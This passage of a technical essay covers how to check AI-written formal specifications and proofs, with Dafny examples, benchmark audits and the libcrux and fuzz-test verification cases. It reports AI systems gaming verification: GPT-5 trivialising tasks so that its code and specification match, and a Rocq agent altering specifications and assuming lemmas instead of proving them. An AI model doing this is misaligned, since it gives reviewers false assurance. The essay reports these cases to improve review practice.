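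GPT-5 did best on the study's newly written problems, producing matching code and specification for 2.65% of them in up to four attempts. Zeng and colleagues found that in many of these solutions, the model had simplified the task until the code and specification were easy to match. Models have improved a great deal since then, but if a system gets credit when its own code and specification agree, it can still earn that credit by making both trivial, however capable it is.

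### Proof or random testing

Feng and colleagues compared specifications on VERINA, another Lean benchmark with human-written references. Their system wrote its own specification for each of 188 problems, and an AI prover called Aristotle tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. They used the condition-by-condition form given at the start of this section, which two unsatisfiable specifications cannot exploit in the way described above. Aristotle proved 150 pairs equivalent. The researchers examined the other 38 by hand:

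| Reason for the disagreement | Problems |
|---|---|
| The reference was faulty | 16 |
| The preconditions differed harmlessly | 14 |
| The task was ambiguous | 3 |
| The new specification was wrong | 3 |
| The new specification was stricter than necessary | 2 |

As in CLEVER, the human-written specification was at fault more often than the AI-written one.

They also tried a faster method, property-based testing, in which a program searches for counterexamples at random. For each test case in a benchmark, the program looks for a result other than the expected one that the postcondition accepts. It tries random values and then small changes to the expected result. On VERINA this found 13 faults in nine minutes, whereas the equivalence proofs took about eight hours.

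On CLEVER, the same method flagged 18 entries, 16 of them for a weak postcondition. Fourteen of the 18 are among the 80 that Sosso and colleagues later found faulty. Two others are tasks where the reference allows the results in any order. The search assumes a single right answer, so it treats a reordered list as an error. Another was flagged because of a bug in the reference code.

The audit judged the last of the 18 tasks to be sound, although GPT-5.4 had also objected to its reference. There may well be a few faults beyond the 80.

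Random testing therefore missed 66 of the 80. Many of those faults appear only on inputs that the benchmark's test cases may not include, such as an empty string or a zero. CLEVER also deliberately uses conditions that a computer cannot evaluate directly, which probably made testing harder. The search took only nine minutes to find 13 faults, so it makes sense to run it first and save the equivalence proof for specifications that pass.

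### When the requirement has two readings

Two careful authors can disagree without either making a mistake. The audit found 13 CLEVER tasks of this kind, including these:

| Task | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Select the positive numbers from a list | Any order will do | Keep the original order |
| Decide whether a list is monotonic, meaning that it only rises or only falls | Equal neighbours are allowed | Each element must differ from the one before |
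| Find where a polynomial equals zero | An approximate answer is enough | The answer must be exact |

In the last task, the function has to return a fraction. The real root of x³ + 2 is not a fraction, so no program can satisfy the task for every input if the root must be exact. The reference allows a small error, but this allowance is not in the task description, so the agents had no way to guess it.

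Sosso and colleagues classified the causes of these disagreements across Claude's runs. Of the 142 causes they assigned, 73 concerned the edges of the input range, such as empty lists or negative numbers. Another 37 concerned the form of the result, including its order. Definitions and the structure of the specification accounted for 22, and the meaning of the task accounted for ten.

Disagreements persisted when the researchers gave Claude examples, test cases and advice, and the number of tasks on which it reported two defensible readings rose from 22 to 31. They then asked it to write a specification for every reasonable reading of the 105 tasks that had no proved equivalence in that run. Of the 290 specifications it wrote, 15 matched a reference. Most of the 105 references were faulty, so a match was often undesirable, but Claude matched only nine of the 24 sound ones.

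Whether a difference is an ambiguity or an error is a matter of judgement. GPT-5.4 labelled the reference faulty on five of the 13 tasks, and all three agents gave the verdict "two defensible readings" on only eight.

A failed equivalence proof is most useful to the reviewer of a verified program when it comes with an input on which the two specifications differ. The reviewer can then ask the user a concrete question, such as whether [1, 2, 2] should count as monotonic, and the user can answer without reading either specification.

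## Reading the specification

The automatic checks compare a specification with code, test cases or another specification. To compare it with the requirement, somebody has to read it. A specification with sensible names and the right general shape is easy to approve, so it helps to follow a fixed procedure:

1. List every theorem that the verifier proved about the functions users will call. List the assumptions too, meaning the preconditions and anything that `dafny audit` or a similar command reports.
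2. Replace each named condition with its definition, and repeat until none of the project's own names are left.
3. Restate each clause in ordinary words, working from the formula and ignoring names and comments.
4. For each part of the requirement, think of a program that gets that part wrong, and find the clause that excludes it.
5. Do the same for error cases and for the smallest inputs, such as an empty list or an amount of zero.

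Step 4 matters most. A reader who asks only whether each clause is true of a correct program will approve a weak specification, because all of its clauses are true.

### A transfer that moves no money

Suppose the requirement is to move an amount from one account to another, and to change nothing if the paying account holds too little. An AI system writes this specification, where `b` lists the balances before the transfer, `r` lists them afterwards, `s` is the paying account and `t` the receiving one:

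```
predicate Moved(b: seq<nat>, r: seq<nat>, s: nat, t: nat, amount: nat)
  requires |r| == |b| && s < |b| && t < |b|
{ r[s] <= b[s] && r[s] + r[t] == b[s] + b[t] }

predicate OthersSame(b: seq<nat>, r: seq<nat>, s: nat, t: nat)
  requires |r| == |b|
{ forall k :: 0 <= k < |b| && k != s && k != t ==> r[k] == b[k] }

method Transfer(b: seq<nat>, s: nat, t: nat, amount: nat)
  returns (r: seq<nat>)
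  requires s < |b| && t < |b| && s != t
  ensures |r| == |b|
  ensures b[s] >= amount ==> Moved(b, r, s, t, amount)
  ensures OthersSame(b, r, s, t)
{ r := b; }
```

The method's own lines look right. They cover the case where the account holds enough money, and they protect everybody else's balance. Steps 2 and 3 turn the postcondition into four statements:

- The number of accounts stays the same.
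- If the paying account holds enough, its balance does not rise.
- If the paying account holds enough, the two accounts' combined balance stays the same.
- Every other balance stays the same.

None of these specifies how much money moves. The method passes `amount` to `Moved`, but the definition of `Moved` never uses it. For step 4, if the balances are [50, 40, 10], transferring 30 from the first account to the second should give [20, 70, 10].

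| Wrong program | Result | What excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the money and never pays it out | [20, 40, 10] | The combined balance |
| Moves the money the wrong way | [80, 10, 10] | The paying account's balance must not rise |
| Also empties the third account | [20, 70, 0] | The other balances |
| Does nothing | [50, 40, 10] | Nothing |
| Moves everything | [0, 90, 10] | Nothing |

The specification accepts 51 results here, one for each amount from 0 to 50. Dafny verifies the body shown, which returns the balances unchanged.

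Step 5 reveals another gap. If the user tries to pay 60 from an account that holds 50, the `Moved` clause doesn't apply, so the program may set both balances to zero. The precondition also excludes transfers from an account to itself, and the reviewer should ask whether users can request one. An empty list is harmless, since there are no accounts to name. Replacing the `Moved` clause with two new ones repairs both faults:

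```
  ensures b[s] >= amount ==>
    r[s] == b[s] - amount && r[t] == b[t] + amount
  ensures b[s] < amount ==> r == b
```

The faulty version is not vacuous, and its precondition can be met. It would also pass Vempaty and colleagues' gate if the predicates were in the specification file. A SPOT on the balances above would have exposed the missing amount. It would have exposed the gap for overdrawn accounts only if its author had also tested an overdrawn account.

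### Giving people less to read

Applying all five steps to every clause takes time, and a project may have thousands of lines of specification. The F* developers recommend reducing the work with rubrics, templates and audits. A rubric is a set of criteria that people fix in advance, preferably as an interface that the verifier can enforce. A template is an example or hint that steers the agent towards a good solution. An audit is any further check that the result matches what people intended, from ordinary code review to SPOTs.

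In the simplest example, people fix the statement that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, and an agent has to prove it. The statement is the rubric, and F* can judge the answer on its own. The template can include the command for running F*, with an option that turns any unproved assumption into an error. The audit checks whether the agent changed any definition and whether the function reverses lists. The second check is necessary because a function that returned every list unchanged would also satisfy the statement.

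A rubric saves the most reading when several programs share it. The agents in the AutoCLRS project had written subtly different specifications for insertion sort, merge sort, heapsort and quicksort. The one for heapsort has an extra condition on the length and guarantees only that the first n elements end up in order. A reader has to work out whether each such difference is harmless. F*'s developers wrote one interface for all four instead. A rough Dafny equivalent is:

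```
abstract module Sorting {
  predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>)
  { forall i, j :: 0 <= i <= j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j] }

  method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
    ensures Sorted(r) && multiset(r) == multiset(a)
}

module MergeSort refines Sorting {
  method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  { /* code and proof */ }
}
```

`MergeSort` inherits the postcondition, and Dafny does not let it add a precondition, so the reviewer reads the `ensures` line only once, no matter how many sorting modules follow.

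With a more elaborate version of the interface, the reviewer doesn't have to read the code to check that it counts every comparison. The sorting routine receives elements of an unknown type, so it can compare them only by calling a function that adds one to a counter, whose type allows it only to increase. After an agent had implemented all four algorithms this way, the reviewer had only four formulas left to read, one for each limit on comparisons.

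A fault in a shared interface affects every program that uses it, so the interface needs careful review. In F*'s *Rubrics as Templates*, an agent wrote an interface for search trees that described each operation by its effect on a mathematical model of the tree. But the interface allowed a trivial model, with only one possible value and no record of any keys. The developers had the agent add laws, for example that a search for a key succeeds after the key is inserted and fails after it is deleted. They also used SPOTs to check the interface.

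With the interface in place, a reviewer of a 1,000-line search tree had to read only a few lines and some definitions. The limits on comparisons depend on the tree's height, for instance, so a reviewer has to confirm that `height` measures height. The interface didn't determine which algorithm the agent used. For a red-black tree, a self-balancing search tree, the agent first implemented a different version from the textbook's, and the developers noticed only when they inspected the code.

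Reviewers also have to check that the specification they approved hasn't been changed. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, describes an experiment in which an AI agent working in Rocq altered specifications and assumed lemmas instead of proving them. Such changes are easy to overlook among thousands of lines of updated proofs. Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements separate from the rest, with at most trivial proofs, so that any change stands out.

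### Asking the user about concrete cases

These practices require a reader who can follow formulas, and many users can't. Lahiri argues that turning what a user wants into checkable specifications, or "intent formalization", is now the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code. AI systems produce plausible code faster than people can examine it. Verifiers have matured over decades, but they need a specification to check code against. AI systems can now draft specifications too, but only the user can judge whether a draft is right, so Lahiri wants tools to get as much information as possible from each question they ask the user.

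Lahiri's view is that not every program needs a full specification. For some software, a few tests at the points where a request is ambiguous may be enough, and a team can add more formal conditions where reliability matters more.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and colleagues built, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then shows the user a possible result for such an input, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined". Suppose the request is to find the shared elements of two lists. The user accepts [2, 3] for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], but rejects [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. TiCoder can then discard every program that keeps duplicates, and the approved example becomes a permanent test.

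In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84% and reduced the developers' mental effort. The study was small, used benchmark problems and concerned code, not formal specifications. The same kind of question would still work for `Transfer`, because anyone can say what should happen when an account holds 50 and its owner tries to pay 60.

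Generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for large programs, as Lahiri acknowledges. The method also depends on disagreement among the candidates, so if they all reflect the same misreading of the request, nothing prompts TiCoder to check it with the user.

### PDD Kit: approving the intent before the code exists

A prototype that GitHub and Microsoft Research presented in November 2026 builds the whole review around the user's intent. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), by GitHub's research group, describes the process roughly as follows:

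1. A team states what it wants in plain language, for example "Only admin accounts get admin tokens."
2. PDD Kit reads the existing code, asks the questions a careful reviewer would ask, and records the answers in a document. Two reviewers must approve it.
3. PDD Kit translates what it can into preconditions and postconditions for Verus. Tests cover the rest, such as the behaviour of an outside cryptography library.
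4. An agent writes the code, and Verus checks the proof. A language model looks for gaps, which go back to the agent. If the specification contradicts itself, the team has to decide what it meant.
5. Before merging the code, people read a "receipt", which distinguishes what Verus proved from what tests checked.

GitHub Next uses the term "vibe verification" for proofs of statements that rule out almost nothing. It considers a green checkmark on the wrong specification worse than no checkmark.

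The design moves the risk to step 3. Users need no background in formal methods, so the people who approve the intent may be unable to check its translation into Verus. The approved sentence may also be incomplete. For example, "Only admin accounts get admin tokens" is true of a program that gives nobody a token, and a faithful translation would accept that program. Reviewers should therefore also apply the wrong-program step to the plain-language document.

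Little evidence exists so far on how well the process works. GitHub Next's diagram shows people spending more time on planning and much less on reviewing code, but it is captioned "illustrative, not measured". Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a Microsoft Research post, reports a trial on the login logic of Pet Store, a demonstration shop written in Rust. The proof work revealed existing bugs, and the developer reviewed only the intent. The result is encouraging, but a trial on one login component cannot show how often the translation into Verus goes wrong or whether the process saves time.

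### Translating the specification back into prose

An AI system can help a reader who does not know Verus or Dafny by restating a specification in English. But if the system has seen the requirement, it may describe what the specification ought to contain instead of what it does contain. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing the work between two models. One translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and the other compares that translation with the requirement without seeing the specification.

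One of their examples is a method that should remove the front element of an array. Adapted to lists, its specification is:

```
method RemoveFront(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures r == a[..|a| - 1]
```

In the blind translation, the result contained every element of `a` except the last. The second model compared this with the English sentence about removing the front and reported the mismatch. For `Transfer`, a good blind translation would not mention the amount.

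To test the method, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement, making the faulty pairs by damaging correct ones. About a third of all the pairs contain a harmless rewrite of the formal statement, so a model could not score well just by noticing edits. Each score below is the average of two rates: the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. Isabelle is another proof assistant.

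| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 84.0% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 88.9% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| Blind translation, then comparison | 93.1% | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% |

Most of the improvement over the second row comes from fewer false alarms. Missed faults matter more to somebody who relies on a proof, and the results for those are mixed. The share of faulty specifications rejected rose from 92.3% to 94.5% in Dafny but fell from 95.9% to 88.4% in Lean.

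Hiding the requirement from the translator seems to matter. When the researchers gave the translator the requirement, the share of faults caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. The two-step procedure itself may matter less as models improve. When the judge was Gemini 3.7 Flash, a stronger model, a version that also gave the judge the specification scored within about a point of a single model with the same list.

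The faults in this benchmark are also fairly artificial. In Isabelle, 92% of the faulty statements were negations of the correct one, and every example was short enough to read in one go. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that used Lean statements written by a model and labelled by people. Back-translation did worse there than showing a model both texts. It is therefore uncertain how well the method finds the omissions that AI systems make on their own.

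In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett add another step, translating the English back into a formal statement and using a formal tool to check whether it is equivalent to the original. If the two differ, a translation went wrong, and their system tries to find and repair the faulty step. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if the original specification omits the amount, accurate translations into English and back will omit it too, and the two versions will match.

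Other studies found errors that AI reviewers overlooked. Agarwal and colleagues' AI judge approved about a quarter of the faulty specifications it read. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge translations of logic problems into Lean. A manual check of 50 cases found six with subtle errors that Claude had missed, such as one predicate substituted for another. It also found that Claude had raised false alarms about logically equivalent wordings. The researchers drew the 50 from groups of unusual cases, so six in 50 is not a general error rate.

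Adding more AI reviewers helps less than expected because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) notes that even different models share mistakes. The contradictory Fresnel statement in *Beyond LLM Judge* passed both a direct comparison and a back-translation. An AI reviewer's objection is therefore more useful than its approval, since a person can check an objection against a concrete case.

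### Whether a specification is easier to read than code

The main argument for reading specifications instead of code is that they are shorter. In the search-tree project, a reader has a few lines to read instead of 1,000, and a sorting specification needs only two conditions, however complicated the algorithm is. Some experienced engineers have stopped reading AI-written code altogether. *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026) describes a small library for coordinating access to shared data. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, never read the implementation, but designed an interface that is hard to misuse and relied on other checks. The work took about three hours of Brooker's time, and Brooker expects the library to have fewer bugs for its size than anything else from a 30-year career.

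Careful reading can find errors. For *AuXSpec*, one researcher compared 300 reference problems in Lean with their descriptions, part by part and without help from AI. The researcher recorded an error only with a test case that exposed it and a corrected file. The researcher found errors in 21 problems, some in the code rather than the specification, and a proof exposed one more, but nobody knows how many remain. The error rate was lower for hard problems (5.5%) than for easy ones (9.7%), possibly because errors in hard problems are harder to spot.

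Spiwack is more sceptical. In the Rocq experiment, Spiwack wrote the specifications for a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true, and left nearly all the code and proofs to an agent. The solver's own specification was simple, but the invariant needed to prove it was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack's first version left things out. This slowed the work but did not endanger the result, since a wrong invariant makes the proof fail. A more serious problem was that Spiwack still had to read the code carefully, because the specification did not cover the choice of algorithm, and the parser and command-line interface had no useful specification. Spiwack concluded that writing the program by hand, without a proof, would probably have been faster.

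The most direct evidence about human readers is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some familiar with formal methods, to judge specifications for a robot playing capture the flag. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which describes what must happen over time. For each one, participants decided whether every plan that met it would win, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it.

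Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants did much better on valid specifications than on those that allowed a loss, which they got wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped after finding one winning plan instead of looking for a losing one. Readers of a weak specification make the same mistake if they picture only the correct program.

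Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but participants who had it were just as confident when they were wrong. Translating the symbols into English did not measurably improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. This is a reason for caution whenever people approve a prose version of a specification.

Earlier studies also found that people misread formal specifications. In one described by Siu and colleagues, students on a verification course read specifications in a language called Z. The students recognised 89% of the symbols correctly, but interpreted only 79% of the implications and 63% of the incomplete operations correctly. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of people trained in another temporal logic, found common misconceptions about what its operators mean, though participants did fairly well at translating formulas into English. Siu and colleagues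 also examined 25 papers that described formal specifications as easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested this on anyone but its authors.

Readers' opinions are a poor substitute for such tests. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language for C rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions, for clarity and for how well they captured the program's purpose. These ratings don't show whether the students would have noticed a missing condition.

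None of these experiments had the same people look for faults in both a program's code and its specification, so they do not show where faults are easier to find. Temporal logic may also be harder to read than a short Dafny postcondition. Siu and colleagues propose two remedies that would also suit program specifications. One is to show readers several specifications and ask which is valid. The other is to present each specification with examples of the behaviour it allows. For `Transfer`, an example would be a transfer of 30 that leaves every balance unchanged.

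## Checking what the proof leaves out

The repaired specification of `Transfer` determines how much money moves between two accounts. This body meets it:

```
{
  if b[s] < amount { return b; }
  r := b[s := b[s] - amount][t := b[t] + amount];
}
```

The last line copies the list of balances with two changes, a lower balance for the paying account and a higher one for the receiving account. Dafny accepts it because the precondition `s != t` guarantees that the accounts are different. Suppose an unverified website calls the compiled method, and a customer asks to pay 30 from the first account into the same account. Dafny checks a precondition only when it verifies the caller, so the program runs anyway. The second change overwrites the first, so balances of [50, 40, 10] become [80, 40, 10], and the customer gains 30.

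The proof is valid and the specification is precise, but neither covers the website. A reviewer needs to know where the verified part of a system ends.

### Finding the boundary

1. List the functions that users or other programs can call. Mark each one as proved, specified but not proved, or unspecified.
2. For each proved function, list the properties covered. A proof that a function's results are right may leave open how long it takes and whether it leaks secrets.
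3. Identify what the proof is about: the source code, the compiled program or a model that somebody wrote separately. Note the version and the platform.
4. Follow an input from the outside to a proved function, and follow the result back. Wherever unverified code calls a proved function, check that it meets the precondition and handles every possible result, including errors.
5. Run the proofs with nothing skipped.

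Step 4 exposes the fault in the website. The history of libcrux, a Rust cryptography library, shows why the other steps matter too.

### Flaws around the verified parts of libcrux

Cryspen, which maintains the libcrux library, has verified many of the library's core modules with F*. In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux's code for ML-DSA, a digital signature scheme, produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two ARM computers. Some ARM chips lack an instruction that the library uses, and the substitute code for those chips, which no proof covered, contained a mistake.

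Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) criticised Cryspen, which it calls CE Labs, for fixing this bug without announcing it. The post, from a firm that audits cryptographic software, also reported four new flaws in libcrux and related libraries, and later added a fifth:

| Flaw | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The code does not reject a shared secret that consists only of zeros | An attacker can make the encryption keys predictable |
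| A message counter returns to 0 after about 4.3 billion messages | The code reuses numbers that must be unique, which can expose messages |
| Each signature has a second valid form | Somebody without the private key can produce a different valid signature |
| Key generation fixes five bits of the random seed too early | There are 2²⁵¹ possible keys instead of 2²⁵⁶, still far too many to search |
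| A wrapper turns a decryption error into a crash | One malformed message stops the program |

None of these bugs contradicts a proof. In the last case, the verified decryption function correctly returns an error, but its unverified wrapper stops the program instead of passing the error on. The counter's overflow check could never trigger because it compared a 32-bit number with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach.

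Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that everything else needs review and testing, and that libcrux is still a pre-release library. He took the blame for the ARM mistake and added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

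The reply also gives figures for HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Its generators turn 245,000 lines of verified F* into 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and add 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C. This supports Bhargavan's view that verification lets reviewers focus on a small part of a library, provided they know which part to review.

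### Flaws in libcrux's specifications and proofs

Symbolic Software answered the claim about verified code the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which reports two wrong specifications and a false lemma in the files for ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key.

ML-KEM compresses numbers by rounding them and later expands them again. To expand a d-bit number x, a program multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Integer division always rounds down, so the program first adds half the divisor:

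**Correct: (3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down.**

**libcrux's specification: (3329x + 1664) / 2ᵈ, rounded down.**

The number 1664 belongs in the formula for compression, which divides by 3329. The mistake changes the results as follows:

| d | x | Correct result | Result in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas disagree on every input when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10, but on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs when d is 11, although Symbolic Software writes that they disagree on every input for all five values. A SPOT that expanded zero would therefore have exposed the mistake for d = 1 but missed it for d = 11.

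The other wrong specification adds polynomials in two incompatible representations without converting one of them. The false lemma states that numbers between 0 and 4095 fit in one bit.

The Rust code was correct in both cases where the specification was wrong. A proof that correct code meets a wrong specification should fail, and the failure would have revealed the mistake. But the build settings made F* accept the proofs in these modules without checking them, which is a form of bypassed proof. For the module with the false lemma, Cryspen's status table had three "yes" entries, including one for correctness. A comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F* had not checked the logical claims.

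Bhargavan had written that all the code must be reverified before developers merge any change, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated run that switched on the skipped modules. A reviewer can settle a disagreement like this by running the proofs.

Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) adds a wrong specification of multiplication on Intel processors. *Verification Theatre* (2026), by Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, brings the total to 13 flaws, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

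Bhargavan's statement may still be literally true if "verified code" means only the code that runs, because the four flaws in specifications and proofs did not make that code produce wrong results. But the flaws removed much of the evidence that its results were right. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, but also found that the two projects differed considerably in how well they documented their scope and whether they ran their proofs automatically.

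Cryspen has since promised, in the security policy of *libcrux 0.0.4*, to publish an advisory for every release that fixes a bug, starting in February 2026. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post hostile to the company, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories."

### Proofs that 239 tests cannot crash

A project can reduce the risk of a wrong specification by proving the same simple property of every program. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-verification company, did this in October 2026 with fuzz tests, short programs that feed random data to a library in search of a crash. A typical one in C looks like this:

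```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    struct doc *d = parse(data, size);
    if (d != NULL) free_doc(d);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls this function millions of times with different data. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude instead proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. For each test, the claim is:

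**For every input under 64 MB, the compiled test exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.**

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, which are functions like the one above. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs that are compiled for RISC-V processors, contain all the library code they need and have a fixed amount of memory. They use a mathematical model in place of Linux.

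The work took a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines, far below the billion that Keles reported for this project. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the same figure, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions.

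A property like this is hard to make vacuous. People had written the tests for another purpose, and an automatic procedure converted them into specifications, so Claude could not loosen a postcondition until a proof succeeded. The precondition is easy to meet, since an empty file is under 64 MB. The property also rejects real programs. According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

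The property is still weak, because if `parse` returned `NULL` for every input, the test above could never crash, but the library would be useless. This matters because Claude changed some of the libraries before verifying them. A reviewer should run each library's ordinary tests on the changed version, and users should check whether their version includes the changes. The model of Linux should also be checked, because if every memory request failed in it, most tests would stop early and the proofs would cover little of the library. Running a test on an ordinary file inside the model would show whether the test reaches the library's main code.

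The proofs also don't cover functions that no test calls, or applications that use a library differently from its test. For example, the test above releases each document once, so an application that releases one twice might still crash. The proofs don't cover programs compiled for other processors either, so they would miss a mistake like the one in libcrux's ARM code, which a RISC-V program does not contain.

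Some fuzz tests check more because they contain assertions. A test for a compression library might compress the data, decompress it and assert that the result equals the original. A proof that this assertion never fails shows that compression loses no data, but a function that copied its input without shrinking it would also pass.

OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to the format's published standard, RFC 1950. Such a proof covers the code's results, but it depends on a correct translation of the standard into a formal specification, so that specification still needs all the checks for weakness.

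### Machine code, source code and models

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a project that, like Anthropic and Theorem's, proves properties of compiled programs, but for x86, the architecture of most desktop computers and servers. This approach avoids compiler bugs and works for programs written in any language. Keles adds that a processor's instructions are probably simpler to model than a high-level language.

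Google DeepMind used the approach on Signal's code in November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof that depend on 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. The proofs cover the secrecy and authentication of Signal's messages in the unmodified machine code. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and Lean accepted a proof only if it matched the approved version. A reviewer can ignore 99.6% of the lines, but the remaining 26,000 are still about five times as many as the lines of specification in Swamy's textbook project.

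A proof about source code doesn't cover everything the compiled program depends on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified, AI-built Lean version of zlib. According to an extract on jmason.ie (2026), the fuzzer found no memory errors in the program itself in 105 million runs. It did find two bugs outside the proofs, one of them a buffer overflow in the runtime system that every compiled Lean program relies on. The result is good evidence for the proofs, but an attacker can exploit an overflow in the runtime as well as one in the program itself.

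The connection between proof and program is weakest when an AI system reads a program, writes a separate model of it, and proves properties of that model. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for a software toolkit, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcome the fixes but argue that such proofs do not show that the program is correct. The model is the AI system's interpretation of the code, so it may omit an error path, and a proof about the model will still succeed.

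Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, so they have an interest in arguing that AI alone is not enough. But their main evidence comes from other researchers. The team behind the benchmark SysMoBench asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm to keep copies on several servers. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, the generated models scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

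An error in a model of ZooKeeper, another system for coordinating servers, shows how a proof can end up describing a different program. The real code keeps only the latest vote from each server, while the AI-written model kept them all. Suppose that a candidate needs two votes out of three. Server 1 votes for A and then switches to B, and server 2 votes for A:

| | Votes on record | Votes for A |
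|---|---|---|
| Real code | Server 1 for B, server 2 for A | 1 |
| AI-written model | Server 1 for A, server 1 for B, server 2 for A | 2 |

A wins in the model but not in the real system, so a theorem about who wins in the model may not hold for the code.

A modelling choice can also make a theorem vacuous. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from *FaithformBench*, a study of AI translation into Lean. The source text contained the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The AI system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable.

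They recommend connecting the model to the code by a mechanical translation that follows the formal rules of the programming language, ideally with a proof that the translator is correct. Fixing a mistake in a translation rule fixes it in every later translation, whereas an AI system may make a new mistake each time. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This can reveal differences but cannot prove there are none. For an abstract model of a protocol, somebody has to show that the model allows everything relevant that the real program can do.

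### Wording a claim of verification

Keles argues that people use "formally verified" for such different things that the phrase should go. The accurate form is that somebody has verified certain properties of a certain object. In the cases above, it could mean any of these:

| Case | Property | Object of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Verified modules of libcrux | No crashes, and correct results | Rust source code |
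| Anthropic and Theorem's tests | No crashes | RISC-V machine code |
| AlphaProof Code | Secrecy and authentication | ARM machine code |
| Cherny's experiment | Whatever the AI system chose to prove | An AI-written model |

Keles also doubts that every part of a program has a complete definition of correctness. A database has a well-defined job, but the quality of a user interface depends on taste and on what its users want. A team can still specify and prove particular properties of an interface.

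A claim should therefore state the property, the scope, the assumptions and the checks that people have made on the specification. For the assumptions, the Ethereum Foundation's description of its work on SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, is a good model. Its list includes the official RISC-V specification, the tools that translate the code and that specification into Lean, and the theorem statements with any axioms they rely on. The following wording has room for all four parts:

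> [Verifier] has checked a proof that [property] holds for [functions, inputs, version and platform]. The proof is about [source code, compiled program or model] and assumes [unproved statements, models and tools]. It does not cover [what a user might expect it to cover]. [Author] wrote the specification, and [reviewer] checked it by [method], with [result].

The last sentence may have to be "Nobody has checked the specification." A project that skips some proofs should say so in the first sentence. For libcrux's module with the false lemma, an accurate first sentence would have been "The default build does not check the correctness proofs."

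For `Transfer`, with the body at the start of this section, a report might read:

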